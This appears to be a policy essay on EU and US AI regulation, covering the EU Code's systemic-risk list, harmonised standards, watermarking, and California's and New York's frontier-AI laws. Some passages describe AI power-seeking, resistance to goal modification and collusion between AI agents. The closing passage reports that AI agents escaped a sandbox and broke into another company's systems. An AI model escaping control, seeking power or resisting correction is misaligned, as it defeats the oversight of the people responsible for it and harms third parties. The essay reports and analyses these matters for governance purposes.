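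Discrimination had a stronger claim than loss of control to a place on the mandatory list under the drafters' early criteria. The second draft suggested checking whether major international documents recognised a risk, whether providers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination easily met all three criteria, while methods for assessing loss of control were still new. The third draft removed these practical criteria on the grounds that they might change and could depend on each signatory's circumstances.

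Recital 110 of the AI Act is the clearest reason the Code includes loss of control. It lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, among them "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Code cites this recital as a legal basis for its list, which is the strongest kind of evidence that the recital shaped it. The recital also covers weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and disinformation, so it accounts for most of the four risks on the final list.

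But the same recital includes "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". The drafters evidently worked from this passage, because the first draft's entry on discrimination also refers to "individuals, communities, or societies". The recital therefore explains why both risks were on the first list, but it doesn't explain why only one remained on the last list.

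Bengio's report is a similar case. The second draft cited its interim version as one of four documents for checking whether a risk was widely recognised, and Bengio and Daniel Privitera helped write both the report and the safety chapter. Yet the report covers far more than the Code's four risks; its other topics include bias, privacy, the environment and effects on jobs. The civil society letter argued against the drafters by quoting the full report's statement that several harms, including biased outputs, "are already well established".

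The four specified risks are closer to those in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which tracked cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. If model autonomy corresponds to loss of control, these are the same four risks that remained in the third draft. The drafters were aware of OpenAI's framework, which was one of nine company frameworks cited in an explainer published alongside the third draft. The civil society letter quotes the explainer's aim of making compliance "as easy as possible" by using a type of framework that "many companies are already using".

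According to the letter, only one of the nine frameworks contained a serious attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and both Google's and Meta's frameworks omitted bias and discrimination. Most providers would have had to do new work if discrimination had been mandatory, whereas several had already written about autonomous models. This probably made it easier to keep loss of control as a mandatory risk, whatever the companies thought of the science.

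The drafters also had principled reasons for keeping loss of control in the Code. It fits the Act's definition well because a model would need advanced capabilities to evade the people supervising it. A recital in the Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are lacking. Under that principle, disagreement among experts is a reason to assess a risk, especially if the harm could be irreversible.

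Signatories still have to work out what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that a California law and a bill in the US Senate also address this risk. Apollo Research, where they work, says on its page *All Governances Papers* that policymakers have no shared understanding of what the term means in practice. One company could test whether its model resists being switched off, another could test whether its model can copy itself to a different computer, and both could report that they had assessed loss of control.

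### Ideas from research in Appendix 1.3

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors, such as a model's access to tools and its number of users. Companies use the list when they analyse risks under Measure 2.1. Some of the propensities come from fairly specialised research, although the appendix cites none of it.

"Power-seeking" is the best known. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, because both help with almost any goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result for idealised decision-makers. In many environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open. The Code lists power-seeking in the same entry as resistance to goal modification, and Omohundro's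 argument also links the two. The third draft added "harmful" before "resistance", presumably because a model that refuses a criminal's attempt to change its goals is behaving well.

The first draft included "colluding" with other AI systems, and the second added "mis-coordination or conflict". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists the same three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail. The match is unusually close, but the report came out in February 2025, two months after the second draft. The drafters may have seen its ideas earlier, or both groups may have used older work on cooperation between AI systems. Economists had already studied a simple form of collusion. In a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other.

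The entry on "lawlessness", which first appeared in the second draft, describes a model that acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person in a similar position would have. In 2022, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe had proposed "law-following AI", arguing that developers should design AI agents to obey the laws that bind humans. The two ideas are similar, but without shared wording or authorship the link is only a resemblance, the weakest grade of evidence. Lawyers commenting on the first draft could easily have suggested the same idea.

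These entries carry less weight than the four specified risks. A signatory has to consider whether lawlessness in its model could contribute to a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to prove that the model is law-abiding. For example, an agent that ignores computer crime laws could make a large cyberattack more likely.

### Too narrow or too broad?

The mandatory list may be short because AI companies wanted fewer compulsory tests and researchers who worry about catastrophes wanted attention on the worst outcomes. The list's match with OpenAI's four categories and the lobbying by Google and Microsoft support this explanation.

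This explanation fits the companies' behaviour better than the researchers'. The same chairs and vice-chairs had made discrimination a mandatory risk in two drafts, and Marta Ziosi, one of those responsible for risk assessment, had worked on algorithmic bias. The final text also departs from company practice. It kept manipulation mandatory in July 2025, although OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April. The drafters added concentration of power at the end, though no company had an obvious reason to ask for its inclusion.

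The drafters relied on the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs called this requirement the core of the definition in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Some of their critics also trace the problem to the Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* calls the link between systemic risk and high-impact capabilities a "conceptual error".

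The civil society letter disputed this reading, noting that the definition names fundamental rights and that Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most advanced ones. The negotiators' letter supports this view, but politicians' later accounts of their intent count for less than the text they adopted.

The order of events is harder to reconcile with the drafters' explanation. The definition didn't change between December 2024 and March 2025, and the second draft had kept discrimination mandatory even though its criteria already included specificity to high-impact capabilities. The definition gave the drafters a respectable legal reason to make discrimination optional but did not require them to. Pressure from companies, directly or through governments, more likely explains the timing.

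Others think even the final list requires too much of companies. Google and Microsoft had argued that the Code's requirements went beyond the Act. Some of the final examples, such as non-human welfare and public mental health, are hard to connect to capabilities that only the most advanced models have. Working through a long list also takes time, though only a modest amount, because a company can remove a risk that lacks the essential characteristics before it has to run any tests. Vagueness may be a bigger problem than length. Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asked whether providers would exploit the ambiguity.

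Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, objected to the choice of mandatory risks. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, it warned that addressing them would leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. It repeated the objection in March, after the drafters had removed discrimination, perhaps the risk on the list with the most evidence behind it.

On the day the Code came out, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs issued a statement asking the Commission to consider announcing that it would apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If it did, the AI Office would be unlikely to act against a company that had removed discrimination from its list of risks.

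## 2023 to 2026: industry standards in European and American rules

The Code covers general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead. The engineers and lawyers who write these standards could draw on two voluntary frameworks for managing AI, published in 2023 by an American government agency and an international standards body.

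### Two ways to manage AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions, which a company that sells CV-ranking software might carry out like this:

- Govern: the company writes policies on AI and decides who answers for each system.
- Map: it records what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, including applicants who don't know it exists.
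- Measure: it tests the software, for instance by comparing how often it shortlists equally qualified men and women.
- Manage: it decides whether to go ahead, deals with the worst problems first and keeps watching after the sale.

The four functions divide into 72 specific outcomes, and companies choose the ones that suit them. NIST issues no certificate and states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so each company decides how large a gap between men and women it will accept. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks and lists more than 200 suggested actions.

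ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, is stricter about procedure. The standard requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, train its staff, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. The company must also compare its safeguards with a list of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out. An outside auditor can certify the company. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, so a certified company could still sell biased software.

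Both documents suit legislators who want a ready-made text. In *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements* (2024), Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis called ISO/IEC 42001 a strong candidate for European adoption because it already fitted the way auditors certify companies.

### The committee that writes the European standards

In May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. It amended the request in 2025 to match the final Act. The two bodies had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its working groups draft each standard by consensus. Anyone from a member country may comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies then vote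 on the result. The Commission checks the approved text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, which would give the standard legal effect.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members from LinkedIn and other public sources. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American corporations.

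The European Commission described a different mix of experts in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. The two counts may differ because they classify people differently. A self-employed consultant, for example, could be an "independent" in one and a consultant in the other. Neither count covers every expert. The questionnaire results are on a platform closed to the public, and the campaigners found fewer than half of the 300-plus experts that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) attributes to the committee.

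The number of seats matters less than who has time to do the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there follow the drafts and at most five write them. Experts or their employers generally pay the travel costs. A multinational can also join the national standards body in every country where it has an office. One expert recalled realising that people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions "all have the same line manager".

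Public money offsets this only slightly. The EU gives about EUR 4.2 million a year, for work across every kind of product, to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standard-setting. The four can't vote on the standards, but they can take part in the discussions and have some influence over the drafting. The small-business organisation runs the working group responsible for the quality and risk management standards, and the trade unions lead a group on making the committee more inclusive.

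Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because JTC 21 doesn't publish its agendas or minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The European Commission answered that its digital department didn't receive those documents directly and had none that gave the experts' affiliations. Yet seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and several had access to the committee's online folders. The Commission also said that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

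Those bodies do earn money from their texts. The German edition of the draft quality management standard costs at least EUR 149.80, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but it didn't rule on minutes or lists of participants, as Anjinho pointed out in a letter of April 2026 (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

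### Whose risk?

A dispute over the meaning of "risk" shaped the European standards. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where the relevant harm is to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

A hypothetical example shows why the definition matters. Suppose CV-ranking software wrongly rejects 2,000 qualified women a year. The company puts the chance of a lawsuit at 1% and the cost of losing one at EUR 5 million, so its expected loss is EUR 50,000, while repairing the software would cost EUR 400,000. A company that considers only its own objectives can rationally leave the fault alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the 2,000 women counts even if none of them sues.

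ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to make a separate assessment of what an AI system could do to individuals and society, and to take the result into account. A careful company would therefore have recorded the possible effects on the 2,000 women. But it would still decide for itself how much weight to give those effects against its other goals.

Large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the European quality management standard, according to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and the ISO/IEC committee and was cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. A Microsoft employee who had edited the ISO text was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management standard. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that the ISO standard "refers to an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act refers to products". The committee eventually agreed to go through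 the ISO text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest. The argument delayed the start of work on the standard by more than a year.

The European Commission also assessed the ISO standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission said that the standard uses a different concept of risk and that its management system has a different purpose. This is an unusually clear case of an official body rejecting a standard that industry wanted in the law.

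### The European replacements

The replacement is a draft standard, prEN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the October 2025 enquiry draft, uses "quality" to mean compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. The company has to identify its legal duties and write a strategy for meeting them. The draft also has chapters on subjects from product-safety law, such as changes to a system after its release, monitoring it on the market and reporting serious incidents.

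The draft's structure retains much of ISO/IEC 42001. It has chapters on planning, support, performance evaluation and other topics familiar from ISO management standards, and an annex maps its clauses to the corresponding parts of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore reuse many of its procedures, but its certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity. Another annex, which is "informative" (optional), describes how to consult people whose rights a system might affect.

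CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and the standard has applied since 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)). A provider that follows it can rely on the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy or fairness of its product.

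The risk management standard is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, went out for enquiry in May 2026. It settles the dispute over definitions by following the Act. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is expressly "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". ISO's general guidance on risk appears only in an optional annex.

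Under this draft, a provider lists the hazards its system creates and works out how each could lead to harm. It estimates the probability and severity of that harm, reduces the risk, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Terms such as "hazardous situation" and "overall residual risk" also appear in the international standard for medical devices, so the drafters probably borrowed from it. This inference rests on matching wording, the third-best grade of evidence, and the draft's introduction supports it by referring to established product-safety methods.

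The draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each company sets its own limit, as it does under the Code.

### How late standards moved the deadline

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, to give companies time to use them before most of the high-risk rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and the way they fitted together. The quality management standard was the first to reach the enquiry stage, but only in October.

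CEN and CENELEC then decided, as an emergency measure, that six of the most delayed drafts could be published directly after a positive enquiry, without the usual final vote. They aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Exactly six of the main drafts, including the one on risk management, had not yet gone to enquiry in early 2026, so these are probably the same six. Skipping the vote saves months, but national bodies lose their last chance to reject a draft after it has been revised in response to comments.

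In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules until standards or other support were ready, but no later than set dates. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and kept only the fixed dates. The rules will now apply to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues note.

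The official reason for the delay was that the standards were late, and the dates support this. On the original timetable, companies would have had to comply about ten weeks before the quality management standard took effect, and without a finished standard for risk management. But the Act did not require the delay. Its duties apply whether or not a standard exists, and Article 41 lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, although it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

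Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed JTC 21 to keep the work at the international level. Nobody has produced direct evidence of this, and the committee would probably have been late anyway, because it had to turn fundamental rights into engineering requirements for the first time. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 certainly used up more than a year of a timetable that had no slack. Companies that opposed the high-risk rules benefited from the delay even if they did nothing to cause it.

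### The Colorado and Texas defences

American states have also let companies use the same frameworks as a defence in court. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and those using the systems had to run a risk management programme. Only the state's attorney general could sue under the act.

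The Act gave a company a defence in discrimination cases if it met two conditions. It had to show that it "discovers and cures a violation" through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the latest version of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict as the Act.

Colorado's defence never took effect. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law leaves out the risk management programme and the defence that went with it.

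The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or do a few other things. A company escapes liability if, for example, it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

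Under the Texas law, following the NIST framework matters to this defence only when a company discovers the violation through an internal review. A company that learns of the problem from a customer's complaint or from adversarial testing has the defence even if it has never used the framework. Summaries that describe the defence as a safe harbour for following NIST, as many do, therefore overstate the framework's role. The defence also has little to protect against, because a violation requires intent and unequal results are not enough to prove it, so a company whose software is biased by accident hasn't broken this law.

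It's also unclear what "complying" with NIST's framework means under these clauses, because NIST wrote it as a menu of outcomes for companies to choose from and warned them not to treat it as a checklist. A court would probably hear rival experts argue over whether a company had chosen sensibly. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to prove because an auditor can certify it, and the standard would very likely count in Texas as another recognised framework. A certificate could therefore help a company defeat a lawsuit there, even though the European Commission considers it unsuitable for Article 17.

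Both states pointed to the latest version of NIST's work, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote in the state legislature. A Texas company that wants the defence has to follow each new version. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### Marking AI-generated content

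Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and that year's amendments did not defer its transparency duties. A separate voluntary code, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, explains how to meet the marking duty.

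Industry already had a candidate standard. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a specification for attaching a signed record to a file. The record shows which tool made the file and how people later edited it, and any tampering breaks the signature. However, a user can lose the whole record by taking a screenshot.

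A watermark is harder to lose because it's part of the content. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a method for text. Before the model picks each token, a program sorts the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, using the previous token as a key, and nudges the model towards green. Readers notice nothing, but anyone who knows the sorting rule can count the green tokens and calculate

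z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Take a text of 200 tokens with γ at one half. Ordinary writing would contain about 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, z is 4.2, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. If someone paraphrases the text and the count falls to 115, z drops to 2.1, which chance alone would produce in about one text in 60. A teacher checking hundreds of essays could no longer rely on it.

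The March 2026 draft of the marking code asked signatories to use both secured metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The two complement each other because metadata carries more detail than a watermark but is more easily lost in copying. C2PA's method fits the metadata requirement well. There is only moderate evidence that the drafters took the combination from industry, because Recital 133 of the Act had already listed watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of origin among the possible techniques.

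### Process or outcome

The table compares what each rule took from its source and what a company has to show.

| Source | Rule | What survived | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, in force | Structure of a management system | A documented process for meeting the Act's duties |
| ISO's general guidance on risk | prEN 18228, draft | An optional annex | A documented process, with limits the company sets itself |
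| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Colorado's 2024 Act, replaced before it applied | Both, by name, in a defence | A process, and a violation found and cured |
| NIST generative AI profile | Texas HB 149, in force | The profile, by name, in a defence | A process, if an internal review found the violation |
| C2PA and watermarking research | Marking code, March 2026 draft | Both techniques | Marks that a detector can find |

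The marking code comes closest to requiring an outcome, because an official can run a detector on a company's images and check whether it finds the marks. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether hiring software is fair enough. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (*Lost in Vagueness*, 2025) found the same problem with robustness, a system's ability to keep working when conditions change. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but gives no measure or threshold, and they doubted that the planned standards would be specific enough to help.

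In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue that this is unavoidable in standards that cover every kind of AI. Missing some harmful posts may be acceptable when moderating a website, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a tool that helps diagnose disease. They would keep the general standards for methods and evidence, and add a profile for each sector with its own limits.

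Their argument is convincing about numerical limits, but it doesn't justify a standard that covers only procedure. Hallensleben himself told Corporate Europe Observatory that the usual focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". A general standard could, for example, require every provider of hiring software to publish its error rates for men and women without saying which rates are acceptable. Authorities could then compare products, and the experts who write a sector profile could use the published rates to set a limit.

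## 2025 to 2026: American laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

California and New York passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to write and follow their own frameworks, whereas Colorado and Texas borrowed frameworks from standards bodies. Before these laws, the federal government had relied on unenforceable promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The commitments were meant to last until regulations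 covering the same issues took effect.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked each one against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Rishi Bommasani was one of the four researchers, and the method follows his Foundation Model Transparency Index.

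The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. At least one company got full marks on six of the eight commitments, so most of them were achievable. Scores were lowest by far on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might protect its model weights well but prefer not to describe how. Some of the 11 companies hardly develop models. But the White House hadn't set up a way to monitor the commitments, so the public couldn't tell which companies were keeping them. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and require public evidence.

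The study's figures gave supporters of legislation a good argument. They did not inspire California's law, because the study came out in August 2025, a month after the law's sponsor had announced its main provisions.

### From a veto to an expert report

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut the models down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). OpenAI and other large companies opposed it. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's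 AI Law*).

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bommasani was a lead writer of the group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Anka Reuel was another author. Both were then vice-chairs of the EU's Code. The report came out on 17 June 2025, about three weeks before the Code.

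Under the group's "trust but verify" approach, companies would disclose how they manage severe risks, and outsiders could check. The report didn't endorse any bill, but on 9 July Wiener expanded an existing one, SB 53, to include many of the report's ideas. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The evidence that the report influenced the law has the best grade. The legislature's findings, at the start of the signed text (GovBuddy's copy, *SB 53*), credit the working group with "sound principles" and cite its report. The Governor of California also states in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) that the law built on the report's recommendations. The table shows how far the law followed them.

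| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | A published framework, and a report on each new model | Companies may redact trade secrets and security details |
| Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | An account of how the company uses outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and the legal protection |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel | Cover for most staff, who must rely on older law |
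| Incident reporting | Reports to the state within 15 days | Most incidents that hurt nobody |
| Thresholds based on more than computing power | A compute threshold, a revenue threshold for the main duties, and a yearly review | Any test of what the model can do |

The rows on evaluators and whistleblowers show the largest losses. Bommasani had co-written the 2024 proposal for a safe harbour for evaluators, and a version of it reached the Code but not California's law. Senator Scott Wiener's announcement of the July amendments, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promised whistleblower protection for "employees and contractors", but the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed the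 narrowing to late amendments. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her job may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that it had drawn on industry's work. It described safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had established voluntarily, but added that not all of these developers reported enough.

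### How SB 53 works

The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Newsom had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but the law he signed has much the same limit.

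A large developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it and comply with it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not separately list harmful manipulation, the Code's fourth mandatory risk.

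The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses what to promise on each. The Code forbids a signatory to proceed when it finds a risk unacceptable, but under California's law, a company has to stop only if its own framework requires it to.

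Each time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. It may put all this in a "system card or model card", so the statute names the format that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018. But it doesn't require test results broken down by group.

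Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a large developer, that cap is far below the AI Act's maximum fine. Most of the deterrence must therefore come from publicity, or from the attorney general finding many violations at once.

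### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

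The amendments to New York's RAISE Act brought it much closer to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a company now risks up to $1 million the first time it breaks the law and up to $3 million each time after that.

New York's law remains stricter in some respects. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to "describe in detail" how they will test for dangerous capabilities (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Because the office is specialized, it could become better than a court at judging whether a framework is detailed enough.

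### A vague promise and a precise one

SB 53 enforces whatever a company has written, which gives companies a reason to write less. Suppose that two fictional companies publish these clauses:

- Company A: "Before we release a model that passes our hacking threshold, outside experts will make at least 200 attempts to defeat its filters."
- Company B: "We will test our safeguards in an appropriate manner, in proportion to the risk."

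Both companies release a model with dangerous hacking skills. Company A's experts run out of time and stop after 150 attempts, fewer than its framework requires, while Company B's make only 20. The attorney general can prove that Company A failed to comply with its own framework by counting the attempts. To penalise Company B, the attorney general would have to convince a judge that 20 attempts were not "appropriate", a word that Company B chose and never defined. Company A is therefore in greater legal danger, even though it tested its filters more than seven times as much.

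SB 53's exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework. Company A would therefore still have violated the law, though its honest mistake could reduce the penalty. Its lawyers will probably recommend Company B's wording for the next edition. Company A can make that change without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

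Defenders of this design point out that the frameworks are published, so customers, journalists and rival companies can compare the two clauses and ask Company B what it considers appropriate. They can also see if Company A drops its figure of 200. Outsiders have already used published policies in this way. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances.

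*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, gives another defence of laws that make companies disclose their methods and results. Governments risk fixing bad rules in place if they regulate too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later. Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair for risk assessment on the Code, so she is another expert who has worked on both sides of the Atlantic.

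Singer and colleagues think California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail a framework needs. After finishing their work on the report, several contributors moved to organisations with a stake in that decision. Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

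The argument from publicity depends on the public understanding what it reads, and vague wording prevents comparison as well as enforcement. California could fix much of this by setting a minimum level of detail, such as requiring every framework to name its tests and the results that trigger safeguards. Companies would still choose the numbers, but they would find it much harder to write a clause like Company B's.

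### The first disputes

In February 2026, OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public allegation under SB 53. OpenAI stated in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it was treating a model as "High capability" in cybersecurity for the first time, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

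OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when a model had high cyber capability "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

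OpenAI published its clarification when it released the model, so it was interpreting its own rule just as the rule applied. The Midas Project had the better argument on timing, because a company that knows its framework is unclear can revise it before a release. The attorney general's office refused to confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had published a framework specific enough to quote.

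The second test came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters turned off. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

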